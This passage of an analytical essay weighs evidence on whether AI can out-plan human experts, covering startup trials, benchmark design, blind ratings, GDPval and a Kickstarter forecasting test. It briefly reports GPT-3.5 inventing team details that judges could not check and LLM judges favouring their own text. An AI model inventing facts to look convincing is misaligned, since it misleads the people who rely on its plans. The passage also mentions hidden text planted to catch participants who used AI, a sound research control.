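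None of this shows whether the theory or the testing was responsible for the results. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two in a trial with 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania. One group learned to test their assumptions quickly, and the other learned to work out a theory first and then test it. About a tenth of each group abandoned their projects. But over 15 months the theory group made $1,494 more profit (p = 0.008), in a country where the average annual income was about $1,100. Their revenue was $1,548 higher, though this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.148). These figures leave out four projects with exceptionally large sales, three of them from the theory group, so including them would probably have increased that group's advantage.

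The theory group more often changed the core of the business and its operations together. For example, if the gas seller starts targeting single people instead of families, she may also need smaller cylinders and different shops. Someone who tests each assumption separately can miss such connections.

A larger project supports the same conclusion. Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace ran eight trials with 1,556 startups in eight countries for *Causal Reasoning and Performance*. According to the 2026 review, founders who learned both theory and testing had 1.7 times the cumulative sales growth of those who learned only testing. Testing alone brought no significant short-term benefit.

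Founders can also succeed by shaping the future themselves, not only by choosing the more promising idea. In *Design-based and theory-based approaches to strategic decisions*, Gambardella and Messinese randomly assigned 308 founders to training in testing theories about the future, training in shaping the future, or a control group. Among the ventures that survived, testing theories led to higher average performance, but shaping the future produced more breakthroughs. The theory group also gave up more often, which may have raised its average by removing its weakest ventures.

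The 2026 review acknowledges that most of these trials come from a small network of researchers who helped develop the method. It also suggests that the lean startup may work better when customers already know what they want and the founder only has to find out what that is. The participants were mostly founders of young or very small firms, so the results may not carry over to the large companies that hire McKinsey.

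### When iteration fails

Trying things out works badly when a step is hard to undo. A company can test a new sandwich in one shop, but it can't learn much by building a tenth of a theme park. It can still test some of its assumptions before building, such as what families would pay for a ticket. Once construction starts, the quality of the forecast matters much more.

Slow feedback limits the number of attempts. Suppose a founder has enough cash for a year, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of working. If testing an idea takes three months, she can try four, and the chance that at least one works is 59%. If testing takes a whole year, as with a crop that has one harvest, she can try only one, and her chance is 20%. She then has much more to gain from picking a good idea at the start.

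A test can cost more than it is worth if its feedback is noisy. In the launch example, if the test were right only 60% of the time, the company could expect $3,600 after paying for it, slightly less than if it launched without testing. It would do even worse if it assumed the test was right 80% of the time and spent money based on the result.

Some decisions come up only once. Two companies can't repeat their merger to find the best approach, although they can study other mergers and try working together on a small project first. Some errors are also too expensive to learn from. If 5% of attempts fail and each failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 per attempt, and a successful retry doesn't recover the money. It makes sense to spend a lot on anticipating errors that could poison customers or bankrupt the firm.

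### Choosing tests, reading results and persisting

Where iteration works, the best plan may be a short loop of testing and revising that many people could write down, such as "Lend out twenty gas cylinders and see who pays for a refill." Planners can still differ a lot in which test they choose and what they conclude from it. The trials with founders suggest that these skills matter, since both groups had the same tools but differed in how they learned to use them.

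A planner can put part of this skill on paper by specifying what to test first, what result would count as failure, and what to do in each case. An AI could beat people at writing such contingent plans, and judges could compare the plans. But nobody can write down a response to every surprise. If several households use the gas to start selling cooked food, for example, somebody has to notice that this might be a better business than the original one.

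Persistence is harder still, because it means continuing after some bad results but stopping after too many. Suppose a good idea has a bad month 40% of the time, a bad idea has one 80% of the time, and months are independent. A founder who quits after one bad month will abandon 40% of her good ideas in the first month. If she waits for three bad months in a row, then after three months she will have abandoned only 6% of her good ideas but will still be paying for 49% of her bad ones. The right rule depends on what a month costs and how many other ideas she has, and it only helps if she follows it.

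The kind of business therefore matters to Ngo's prediction. Among companies facing mergers and new factories, where tests are expensive, better foresight could give AI a large average lead in written plans. When a shop can try a new product every week, its results depend more on how whoever carries out the plan responds to each trial. Ngo expected the best humans to stay ahead of AI at pursuing a plan over several days, and that skill matters more when a business can test often.

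## Which humans the AI has to beat

An AI could write better plans than most consultants but worse plans than the best one, so whether it beats humans depends on which humans we compare it with.

The AI could be compared with a typical professional, such as an ordinary restaurant consultant planning a restaurant. Ngo compares it with the best single person across all the domains. A stricter standard is the best specialist in each domain. The AI could also compete with a team, which can combine specialists and divide up the work. All four standards involve people with relevant experience. Ngo explained in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that he compares AI with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks.

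Two of these standards are easy to confuse. Let s(h, d) be the quality of person h's plans in domain d, and let w(d) be the weight we give that domain, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

best single person = maxₕ [ Σ_d w(d) × s(h, d) ]

best specialists = Σ_d [ w(d) × maxₕ s(h, d) ]

The best single person is the one with the highest average score across the domains. The specialists' score is the average of the highest scores in each domain. It can never be lower than the best single person's average, and the two are equal only if one person is the best, or ties for best, in every domain.

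Here is an example with three equally weighted domains:

| Planner | Restaurants | Shipping | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurateur | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Shipowner | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Software founder | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 |
| AI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The AI beats every individual on average, so it meets Ngo's standard. But it loses to a specialist by three points in every domain. It might even lose to typical professionals. If a typical restaurant consultant scores 7 on restaurants, and typical professionals in the other two domains do equally well, the AI loses to them in all three domains.

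### Is the best single person too easy to beat?

The more domains we include, the easier Ngo's standard is to meet for an AI that is fairly good at everything. With only restaurants and shipping, the restaurateur would average 6.5 and beat the AI. With twenty domains, a specialist who scores 9 in one and 4 in the rest averages 4.25, so an AI that scored 4.3 everywhere would beat all the specialists, although its restaurant plans would be barely better than a shipowner's.

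This assumes that people are good at only one thing, but some planning skills, such as reading accounts and questioning customers, are useful in most businesses. Suppose there are 10,000 planners and 100 equally weighted domains, and scores in each domain follow a bell curve. The best specialist in a domain will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average planner. If skills in different domains are unrelated, the best single person will average only about 0.4 standard deviations above, because each person's strengths and weaknesses mostly cancel out. If scores in any two domains have a correlation of 0.25, the best single person will average about 2.0 above. How demanding Ngo's claim is therefore depends on how far planning skill carries over between businesses.

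Even an easy version of the claim matters to someone who can afford only one adviser. Suppose the owner of a small company doesn't know whether her next problem will concern food, shipping or software. She can expect a score of 6 from the AI and 5.67 from any one of the experts. If she hired all three but couldn't tell who was right for which problem and picked one at random each time, she could still expect only 5.67. However, an owner who needs only restaurant plans should hire the restaurateur.

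### Conditions of a fair comparison

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came close to the specialist standard in a different field, AI research. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and used the best attempt at each task as the human score. The experts and the AI models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, without being told whether it was working for a person or a model, so a better result reflected better planning.

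Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip and last up to 120 hours. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the researchers paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much. So AI can beat specialists at some kinds of planning. But the best of two or three experts may be far from the best in the world. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and few business plans have either.

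Taking the best attempt can also set the human standard too high, because the winner is often partly lucky. If two equally skilled people each make one attempt, the better result will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above what they would normally achieve. With 100 people, the best result will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of plans to choose the best person and another to score that person.

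Many studies don't report the conditions in enough detail to judge whether they were fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline (a score from people to compare the AI with), but only one stated a time limit. Budgets matter too. If an AI's plan costs $5 and a consultant's costs $5,000, an equal budget would let the AI write a thousand plans and submit the best one, provided it could identify it. Jaffe and Sherburn think spending as much on the AI as on the experts could improve its results substantially.

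A fair comparison also has to settle what the planners may know and whom they may talk to. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared AI with professionals on office tasks from 44 occupations, giving both the same request and files. It left out tasks that require talking to other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and found that models did worse when the request contained less context. But a shipping consultant might learn more from a phone call to a port manager than from any file. We could give the AI a transcript of the call, but then the comparison would not measure the consultant's skill in knowing whom to call and what to ask.

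Ngo and Steven Byrnes disagreed about private knowledge in the comments on Ngo's post. Byrnes pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten, using intuitions built up over many years, could answer in a second some questions about string theory that no AI of the time could answer at all. Byrnes suggested that the humans in Ngo's framework should start with only the knowledge that is written several times on the internet. Ngo thought it was unfair to test an AI on the exact questions that one expert has been studying. This is reasonable for measuring general ability, but a company usually wants answers to the kind of question its own veterans have been studying. A comparison that excludes what those veterans know leaves out one of the main reasons to ask them.

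Comparing the AI with an unaided human measures how good the AI is, while comparing it with a human who uses AI shows whether the person adds anything. In the example above, a restaurateur who used her own restaurant plans and copied the AI's for everything else would score 9, 6 and 6, an average of 7. The AI alone could never beat a person who knew when to copy it, so Ngo's prediction makes sense only if the human works without AI.

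People who work without AI are getting harder to find, and it is getting harder to check that they aren't using it. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked managers to predict which projects would raise more money. To catch those who used AI, they hid invisible text in the project descriptions that told LLMs to use special words. They also logged pasting and excluded anyone who typed faster than 100 words a minute. Three investors did a similar task on camera, with printed descriptions and no other technology.

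### Which businesses count, and for how much

The choice of domains can favour the AI or the humans. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. This covers a lot of valuable work but leaves out most jobs where people handle goods or machines. Ngo's list of McKinsey clients leaves out food stalls and most other businesses that could never afford McKinsey's fees. It is also unclear whether a client that hired McKinsey fifty times should count once or fifty times.

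One very large business can decide the result if we average the plans' earnings in dollars. Suppose an AI and a human each write plans for ten companies. Nine have annual revenue of $50 million, and at each one the AI's plan earns $1 million more than the human's. The tenth has revenue of $50 billion, and there the AI's plan earns $100 million less.

| What we average | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Money | The human, by $9.1 million per company |
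| Money as a share of each company's revenue | The AI, by 1.78% of revenue |
| Number of companies where each plan is better | The AI, by nine to one |

Someone who owns all ten companies should care about the money, while someone who runs one of them but doesn't know which might care more about the share of revenue. The drawback of counting wins is that nine tiny improvements outweigh one bankruptcy.

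The scoring method can also change which human is best. The 30 Kickstarter crowdfunding projects that Csaszar and colleagues used raised between $10 and $481,926 each, and the top project received 36% of the total. One investor ranked the projects more accurately than the managers' combined ranking did, with a rank correlation of 0.45 against 0.19, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. But the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the investor's raised 50%. The managers made more mistakes overall, but fewer about the projects that raised most of the money.

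Jaffe and Sherburn used a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so low scores pull the result down more. By this measure, the three experts' scores in the earlier example fall from 5.67 to 5.24, while the AI's stays at 6.

### Teams

A company that hires McKinsey normally gets a team. A plan for a large manufacturer might need a financial model, interviews with dozens of managers, and knowledge of the industry and local law. One person could rarely do all this in the time available. Team members can also catch each other's mistakes.

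If the three experts in the example worked as a team and always followed the right specialist, they would score 9 in every domain. If they gave everyone an equal say and ended up with plans of average quality, they would score 5.67 and lose to the AI. A team is therefore much harder to beat only if its members recognise who knows best.

Ngo's notation (t,n)-AGI describes a system that beats n humans working together for time t. If a project takes five consultants two months, a system that reliably beat them at that kind of project would be a (2 months, 5)-AGI for it. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion humans working together for a year. A commenter objected that nobody could organise such a contest, but a contest against five consultants is practical.

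Researchers sometimes use a group standard without calling it one. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most human scores on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, came from majority votes, often among five people. The human score for one task was instead an average of individual scores. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time.

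McKinsey's teams are no longer a purely human standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm's head of technology and AI regards Lilli, its in-house AI tool, as a member of every team. By January 2026, the firm had about 20,000 AI agents alongside its 40,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026). McKinsey also describes a software project that had needed a team of about ten people and now has four, plus AI agents. Beating such a team would mean beating people and AI together, which goes well beyond what Ngo predicted.

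### Stand-ins for experts

Top executives rarely have time for experiments, so researchers usually recruit other people to stand in for them. The results then depend on how those people differ from the executives.

Allen and McDonald compared AI with 249 MBA students who had played a business simulation. Each student played alone for an hour or two, and only the first attempt counted. An experienced executive with a staff and more time might do better, so beating the students is easier than beating real strategists. But the students were taking a course on the kind of problem in the simulation, which probably helped them. Recent students may also have used AI despite instructions not to. Allen and McDonald call the comparison imperfect and use it only for context.

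Csaszar and colleagues recruited their 346 managers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The managers reported their own experience, received $7.50 plus a chance of a bonus, and compared only three pairs of projects each. People risking their own money would probably try harder, so this setup makes the AI look better. Pooling the managers' answers makes the AI look worse, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. We also can't tell from the pooled score how well the best manager would have done. The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. They ranked all 30 projects, but with only three investors, the best score depends a lot on who happened to take part.

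*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used applicants to a startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. They plan for real businesses that they know and care about. But many are beginners, and they write to win a place, so their applications may leave out the doubts and fallback options in their actual plans. A judge who sees only the application may therefore underrate their planning.

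Poor pay and weak incentives can lower human scores even on simple tasks. Declerck and colleagues found that the people who set the human score on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour. They recommend training and paying people properly, and publishing each person's answers to show how the best and worst did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires researchers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

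Even a good sample of experts may not include the best one. If expert skill follows a bell curve and an AI is one standard deviation better than the average expert, about 16% of experts are still better than the AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people agreed that he was the best human player. Csaszar and colleagues point out that nobody knows who the best strategist is, or how to find out. A chess player can show their skill over thousands of games, but few planners see more than a few dozen of their plans carried out. Researchers can therefore show that an AI beats a group of strong planners, but not that it beats every individual human.

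## Blind ratings of written plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reports an early blind rating that compared AI business plans with plans from real founders. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already behind the best models but was the only one at the time that could handle long enough texts. The results are now out of date, but the design is a good introduction to what blind ratings can measure.

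### Founders against GPT-3.5

The founders had applied to a European accelerator that gave each accepted startup €30,000, office space and mentoring. It received 309 applications in 2021 and 2022 and accepted 27. The researchers excluded applications that were incomplete, in the local language or of unusual length, then randomly picked five accepted and five rejected ones from the rest.

Each application described a problem, a solution, the market and how the startup would reach customers. GPT-3.5 got only the founder's description of the problem and wrote the other three parts. The researchers also had it write shorter and longer versions, and used whichever came closest to the founder's word count.

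The judges were 250 people in the United States with experience of investing in private companies. On average, they had been investing for 4.6 years and had made 3.7 investments. Each judge read plans for all ten businesses and was randomly shown either the founder's version or the AI's. They rated each plan from 1 to 10 on writing, innovation, execution, viability and investment potential, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

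The AI plans scored slightly higher than the founders' plans, by 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI score would exceed a randomly chosen founder score about 54% of the time. The judges recommended 57% of the founders' plans for the accelerator and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the AI's.

The lead depended heavily on the founder. The table gives average scores, in standard deviations above the rejected founders' own plans.

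| Who described the problem | Founder's plan | AI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Founders the accelerator rejected | 0 | 0.29 |
| Founders the accelerator accepted | 0.55 | 0.55 |

GPT-3.5 beat the weaker founders and tied with the stronger ones. This falls far short of beating every human, since even the stronger founders were just five of the accelerator's successful applicants.

The AI's own plans also scored 0.26 higher when an accepted founder had described the problem. One reason is that the judges read the founder's description in both versions, so it counted towards the AI's score. A well-chosen problem may also have made it easier to find a good solution. Either way, the AI got credit for human work, and finding the problem can be the hardest part of planning. If International Harvester's planners had described the company's problems to an AI, it might have overlooked the inefficient factories,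 as they did.

### Why the AI scored higher

Judges might mark founders down for hasty spelling mistakes, so Csaszar and colleagues had an LLM correct the typos and formatting in the founders' plans without changing the content. Differences in style remained, and the AI plans still scored 0.23 standard deviations higher for writing. They had the same lead for execution, but only 0.09 for investment potential, 0.07 for viability and 0.02 for innovation, which is no clear difference. The AI plans were ahead mostly in how well they were written and how thoroughly the steps seemed to have been thought through.

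The instructions may have helped with the second of these. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a longer version, they told it to add "flair" and details investors would like to know, and they listed the execution plan, innovation, viability and other things the judges would score. The founders had instead answered the accelerator's four questions.

The same list included details about the team, which GPT-3.5 would have had to invent if the founder hadn't mentioned them. The judges had no way to check these details, so a founder who admitted she hadn't found an engineer yet could score lower than an AI that made one up.

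The study also covered only ten businesses. With 250 judges, the average rating of these plans is quite precise, but the AI's lead might be different for other businesses. If the lead varied between businesses with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over ten would typically be off by about 0.1 (0.3/√10), which is most of the lead. Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the higher-rated ones would have worked better.

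### What a judge's score is worth

The judges' scores did contain some information. The judges recommended about 65% of the plans from founders the accelerator had accepted, but also about 50% of those from founders it had rejected. The accelerator's decisions were also opinions rather than business results.

In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues examined how plans are judged. A startup competition at an elite business school gave them ten rounds of entries, 138 of them entirely in text. Three to five venture capitalists or other investors had scored each one. The researchers told an LLM to act as an experienced venture capitalist who had written a textbook on startups. It listed each plan's pros and cons under ten headings, picked out the strongest and weakest points, and then gave scores. The researchers averaged the scores from three such attempts.

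The AI's scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average. The correlation was similar for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so it did not come only from training data about which startups became famous. Agreement between the AI's and judges' scores was highest for finances and lowest for innovation.

By a related measure of agreement, the AI scored 0.51 with the judges' average, while individual judges scored only 0.25 with each other. This makes the AI look more reliable than it is, because an average is easier to agree with than a single person. If individual judges correlate at 0.25, we can work out how well one judge should agree with the average of four others:

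0.25 / √[(1 + 3 × 0.25) / 4] ≈ 0.38

The AI's 0.52 is still better than this. By the same reasoning, it is about what we would expect from averaging two or three judges. An AI could therefore save a competition some first-round work if the aim is to reproduce what its judges would have said.

A single AI evaluation is less dependable than several combined. Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, compared rankings by LLMs and human experts in two studies with 60 business models each. They varied the LLM, the role it was told to play and the wording of the request. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations doesn't remove a bias they all share.

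Blind ratings help only if the experts can tell which plans will work. McKenzie and Sansone (2019) tested this in *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, using a large business plan competition in Nigeria. Three years later, the judges' scores did not correlate with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as their age and line of business, predicted these outcomes slightly. Machine learning was not noticeably better than simple models, and no method predicted the outcomes well.

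This is a serious problem for using ratings to measure plan quality, but it doesn't prove that the judges couldn't recognise a good plan. Luck and execution weaken the link between a plan's quality and its results. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3. If judges agree with each other at 0.25 because they all partly recognise true quality, each judge's scores have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with that quality. Their correlation with results is then only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which would account for about 2% of the differences in results between businesses. Ratings that barely predict results could therefore come from judges with real skill or from judges who agree because they all like confident writing.

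If the same correlation of 0.15 between ratings and results applies here, GPT-3.5's lead of 0.14 standard deviations over the founders in ratings suggests a lead of about 0.02 in results. Even that assumes an AI plan would do as well as a founder's plan with the same rating, which is doubtful if the AI is better at sounding convincing. Tests of foresight, such as the one with Kickstarter projects, compare judgments with results directly.

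### Newer models and professional documents

The best-known blind comparison with newer models is OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. Other experts in the same occupation compared the professionals' work with an AI's, both unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the main results cover 220 tasks.

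At first the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In updated results, a newer model won or tied about 74%. A score of 50% is often called parity, but ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI with that score would lose more often than it won if there were any ties. At 74%, the human won only about 26% of the comparisons, so the AI won more often than it lost unless almost half were ties.

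What this means for planning is less clear, because GDPval's results are broken down by sector, occupation, file type and the time a task takes, but don't separate plans from other work. Many of the tasks have little to do with planning a business. In one, an accountant has to report the profits and losses of a music tour, and the occupations include film editors, social workers and concierges. An AI could score 74% overall and do much better or worse on business plans.

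The request in each task also says exactly what the expert wants, while much of the work in real planning is deciding what the question should be. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing. Models also won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. A consulting project can take months. These results are from 2025, and newer models may handle incomplete requests and long tasks better.

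A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing work was. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm if used. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work made up under 2% of everything it produced.

For business plans, even 2% could determine the answer, because Ngo's prediction is about average results, and one bankruptcy can outweigh dozens of small wins in an average.

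Experts also disagree about GDPval tasks, with pairs of experts giving the same verdict 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that experts make independent mistakes, we would expect this rate from judges who are each right about 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare models over hundreds of tasks, but not to rely on a single verdict about one plan.

There is a little evidence on whether GDPval scores predict anything outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares them with how businesses use the company's models. Departments tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most advanced models faster when GPT-5.6 had improved more at their kind of work. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments,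 chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 15% of the time. Greater use also doesn't show that the work succeeded, since people may turn to an AI for work that looks good before they find out whether it is good.

### Does polish sway the judges?

Polished writing and neat headings can help a plan win approval, but they don't make customers want the product, so judges who reward them may overrate the plan.

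GDPval gives some reason to think that presentation affects ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 had the higher overall score and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that both models scored much better on some formatted files than on plain text. Claude won 48% of the time with PowerPoint presentations and 46% with PDFs. The article suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals can raise scores even when the content is no better. But Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the work itself may explain part of the gap.

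An experiment with GPT-5 is more informative, because the tasks stayed the same. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. The researchers gave it new general instructions to look at each page as an image, fix the layout, avoid unnecessary words and check that its work was correct. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, since GPT-5 was also checking its work for errors. Still, 5 points is as large as the AI's lead over the founders in recommendations for the accelerator.

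Style can also reveal who wrote a plan. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names of models from the files but did not change the text. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Experts who recognised an AI's work might have marked it down out of dislike for AI, or up because they were impressed that a machine could do it. We don't know which was more common, or whether either made much difference.

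Replacing the human judges with AI would save a lot of time, but it wouldn't solve the problem. The GDPval team trained an AI grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks. Its verdicts and those of two other small models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, matched 72% to 77% of the time. That is slightly higher than the agreement between human experts, but models trained on similar text could agree because they are biased toward the same style.

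AI judges may also favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that LLMs gave their own text higher scores than other text that people considered equally good. *Joules-to-GDP* guarded against some biases by hiding the authors' identities and balancing the order in which the judge saw the two pieces of work, but the judge could still recognise and favour a familiar style.

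Correcting typos in the founders' plans was a small step toward separating style from substance. Researchers could go further by having the same editor rewrite the AI's plan and the human's in one style, or by reducing both to a list of proposed actions, costs and reasons. If the AI's lead then disappeared, it was probably due to the writing.

### The same advice for different companies

A judge who reads only one plan per company can also miss that the AI gives every company much the same plan. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona found signs of this, which they called "trendslop", and described their results in Harvard Business Review. Rogelberg (2026) describes the study in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

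The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each one, the model had to choose between two ways of handling a common dilemma, such as whether a company should use technology to replace workers or to help them do more, or whether it should aim for short-term or long-term growth. They reasoned that models that took each company's situation into account would choose differently for different companies.

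The seven models' answers usually clustered around the same option. For example, they tended to favor helping workers and thinking long-term. Many of these preferences stayed strong when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons first. ChatGPT sometimes refused to choose and recommended both options. The researchers think the models picked up these preferences from the good or bad associations words have in their training data, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

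When a question contains few details, it is sensible to recommend the option that is usually better, even if everyone then gets the same advice. Suppose helping workers is the better choice for 70% of companies. An adviser who always recommends it will be right more often than a consultant who studies each company carefully but is right only 65% of the time. The study shows that the models have strong preferences, but it doesn't measure how often those preferences are wrong.

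The companies in the other 30% get the wrong advice every time. The researchers warned that an LLM "can sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering its user towards a fashionable idea. A blind judge who favours the same idea would rate such a plan highly. Companies would also gain no advantage over competitors that received the same plan.

Shared preferences also limit the value of pooling AI judges. If seven models all favour long-term growth, they will give higher average scores to plans that promise it, and adding more models with the same preference won't correct this.

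The researchers still thought LLMs could help managers find alternatives and blind spots, especially managers who know about these preferences and push back. A more useful way to compare planners would be to change one important fact about a company and ask for a new plan. If a retailer has three months of cash left instead of three years, a good planner should stop recommending a five-year investment. Judges could then score whether the plan changed when it should have, which they can't tell from a single plan.

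## Predicting which ventures will succeed

Tests of foresight matter for planning because choosing a plan involves predicting which option will do best. If an AI predicts better than any human, and can also come up with options at least as good as a human's, it should choose better plans.

Suppose a planner has ten options whose true values follow a bell curve, and picks the one she predicts will do best. If her predictions correlate with the true values at r, her choice will on average be about 1.54 × r standard deviations better than a random one. That gain is 1.14 standard deviations when r = 0.74 and 0.69 when r = 0.45. A planner with r = 0.45 could nearly match the better forecaster by choosing from a hundred options, which raises the multiplier to 2.51 and her gain to 1.13. An AI can write a hundred options in minutes, so it might combine more options with more accurate predictions.

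This assumes that both planners start with equally good options. If the AI's options were half a standard deviation worse on average, its lead would disappear. A hundred variations on one idea are also much less useful than a hundred different ideas. The argument also depends on the AI being good at predicting the results of its own options, but most tests of foresight use other people's projects.

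### The Kickstarter tournament

Csaszar and colleagues tested foresight on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the results in training. The models and the people made their predictions within the same 72 hours, around 1 November 2025, and the researchers posted the predictions to a public archive before the results were known.

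GPT-5 summarized each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out names and the money raised so far. Nineteen LLMs then compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons each. In each comparison, the model wrote an analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. The number of wins determined the ranking. The 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons, while each of the three MBA-trained investors ranked all 30 projects.

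The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the money raised:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of projects and d is how many places a project's predicted position is from its actual one. Because d is squared, one large error can lower ρ more than several small ones. Suppose someone predicts how five food stalls will rank by sales. If she swaps the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other, four stalls are each off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If she puts the bestseller last but has the other four in the right order, Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0, even though she has ordered six of the ten possible pairs correctly.

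| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the comparison slightly favours Gemini because the best of nineteen models probably had more luck than the best of three investors. Some models did much worse. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the LLMs, although they did well on most common benchmarks.

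The researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants. Gemini scored 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer scored 0.69, so their success was probably not luck. But GPT-5 Mini, which had come second among the models, fell to 0.49.

### A simple rule that beats the investors

Among the first 30 projects, the eight that raised most were all physical products, including a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, and the nine that raised least were all apps, software or websites. By our calculation from the amounts that Csaszar and colleagues list, simply ranking every physical product above everything else gives a rank correlation of 0.63 with the money raised, which is better than any of the human scores. If we toss a coin whenever two projects are of the same kind, this rule orders about 69% of pairs correctly.

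Finding a rule that fits known results is easy, but this one also scores 0.58 on the second set of projects. The better models may have succeeded largely by using the fact that Kickstarter backers prefer gadgets to apps. Their instructions, which described each model as an expert crowdfunding analyst, may have helped. The managers' instructions referred to startup ventures, and only the project summaries mentioned crowdfunding.

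Knowing what backers like is real foresight, and the managers and investors could have used it too. But it doesn't help a founder who already has an app and wants to know how to sell it. All her options concern the same app, so she needs a forecaster who can tell similar projects apart. Gemini could probably do this to some extent. The rule orders 87% of the mixed pairs correctly. If Gemini did equally well on those, it must have been right on about 71% of the pairs where both projects were of the same kind.

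The tournament also measured only how much money strangers would pledge. A project can raise $400,000 and then fail to deliver its product or make a profit. Every forecaster saw only the same short summary, so the investors couldn't try a prototype or question the founder, as they might before a real investment. Csaszar and colleagues think their results apply best to early screening, when an investor has many proposals to sort and success depends mainly on the market.

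Even for screening, the AI's lead depends on what counts as success. Eleven LLMs picked a top five that raised more than 83% as much as the actual top five, but so did the managers. An investor who cared only about the biggest successes could have relied on the managers almost as well as on the best models.

### How AI compares with the best forecasters

The managers and investors had relevant experience but were not chosen for their forecasting records. Tests on other subjects compare AI with people who have such records.

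ForecastBench is a benchmark that includes predictions by superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving an 80% chance to an event that occurs scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

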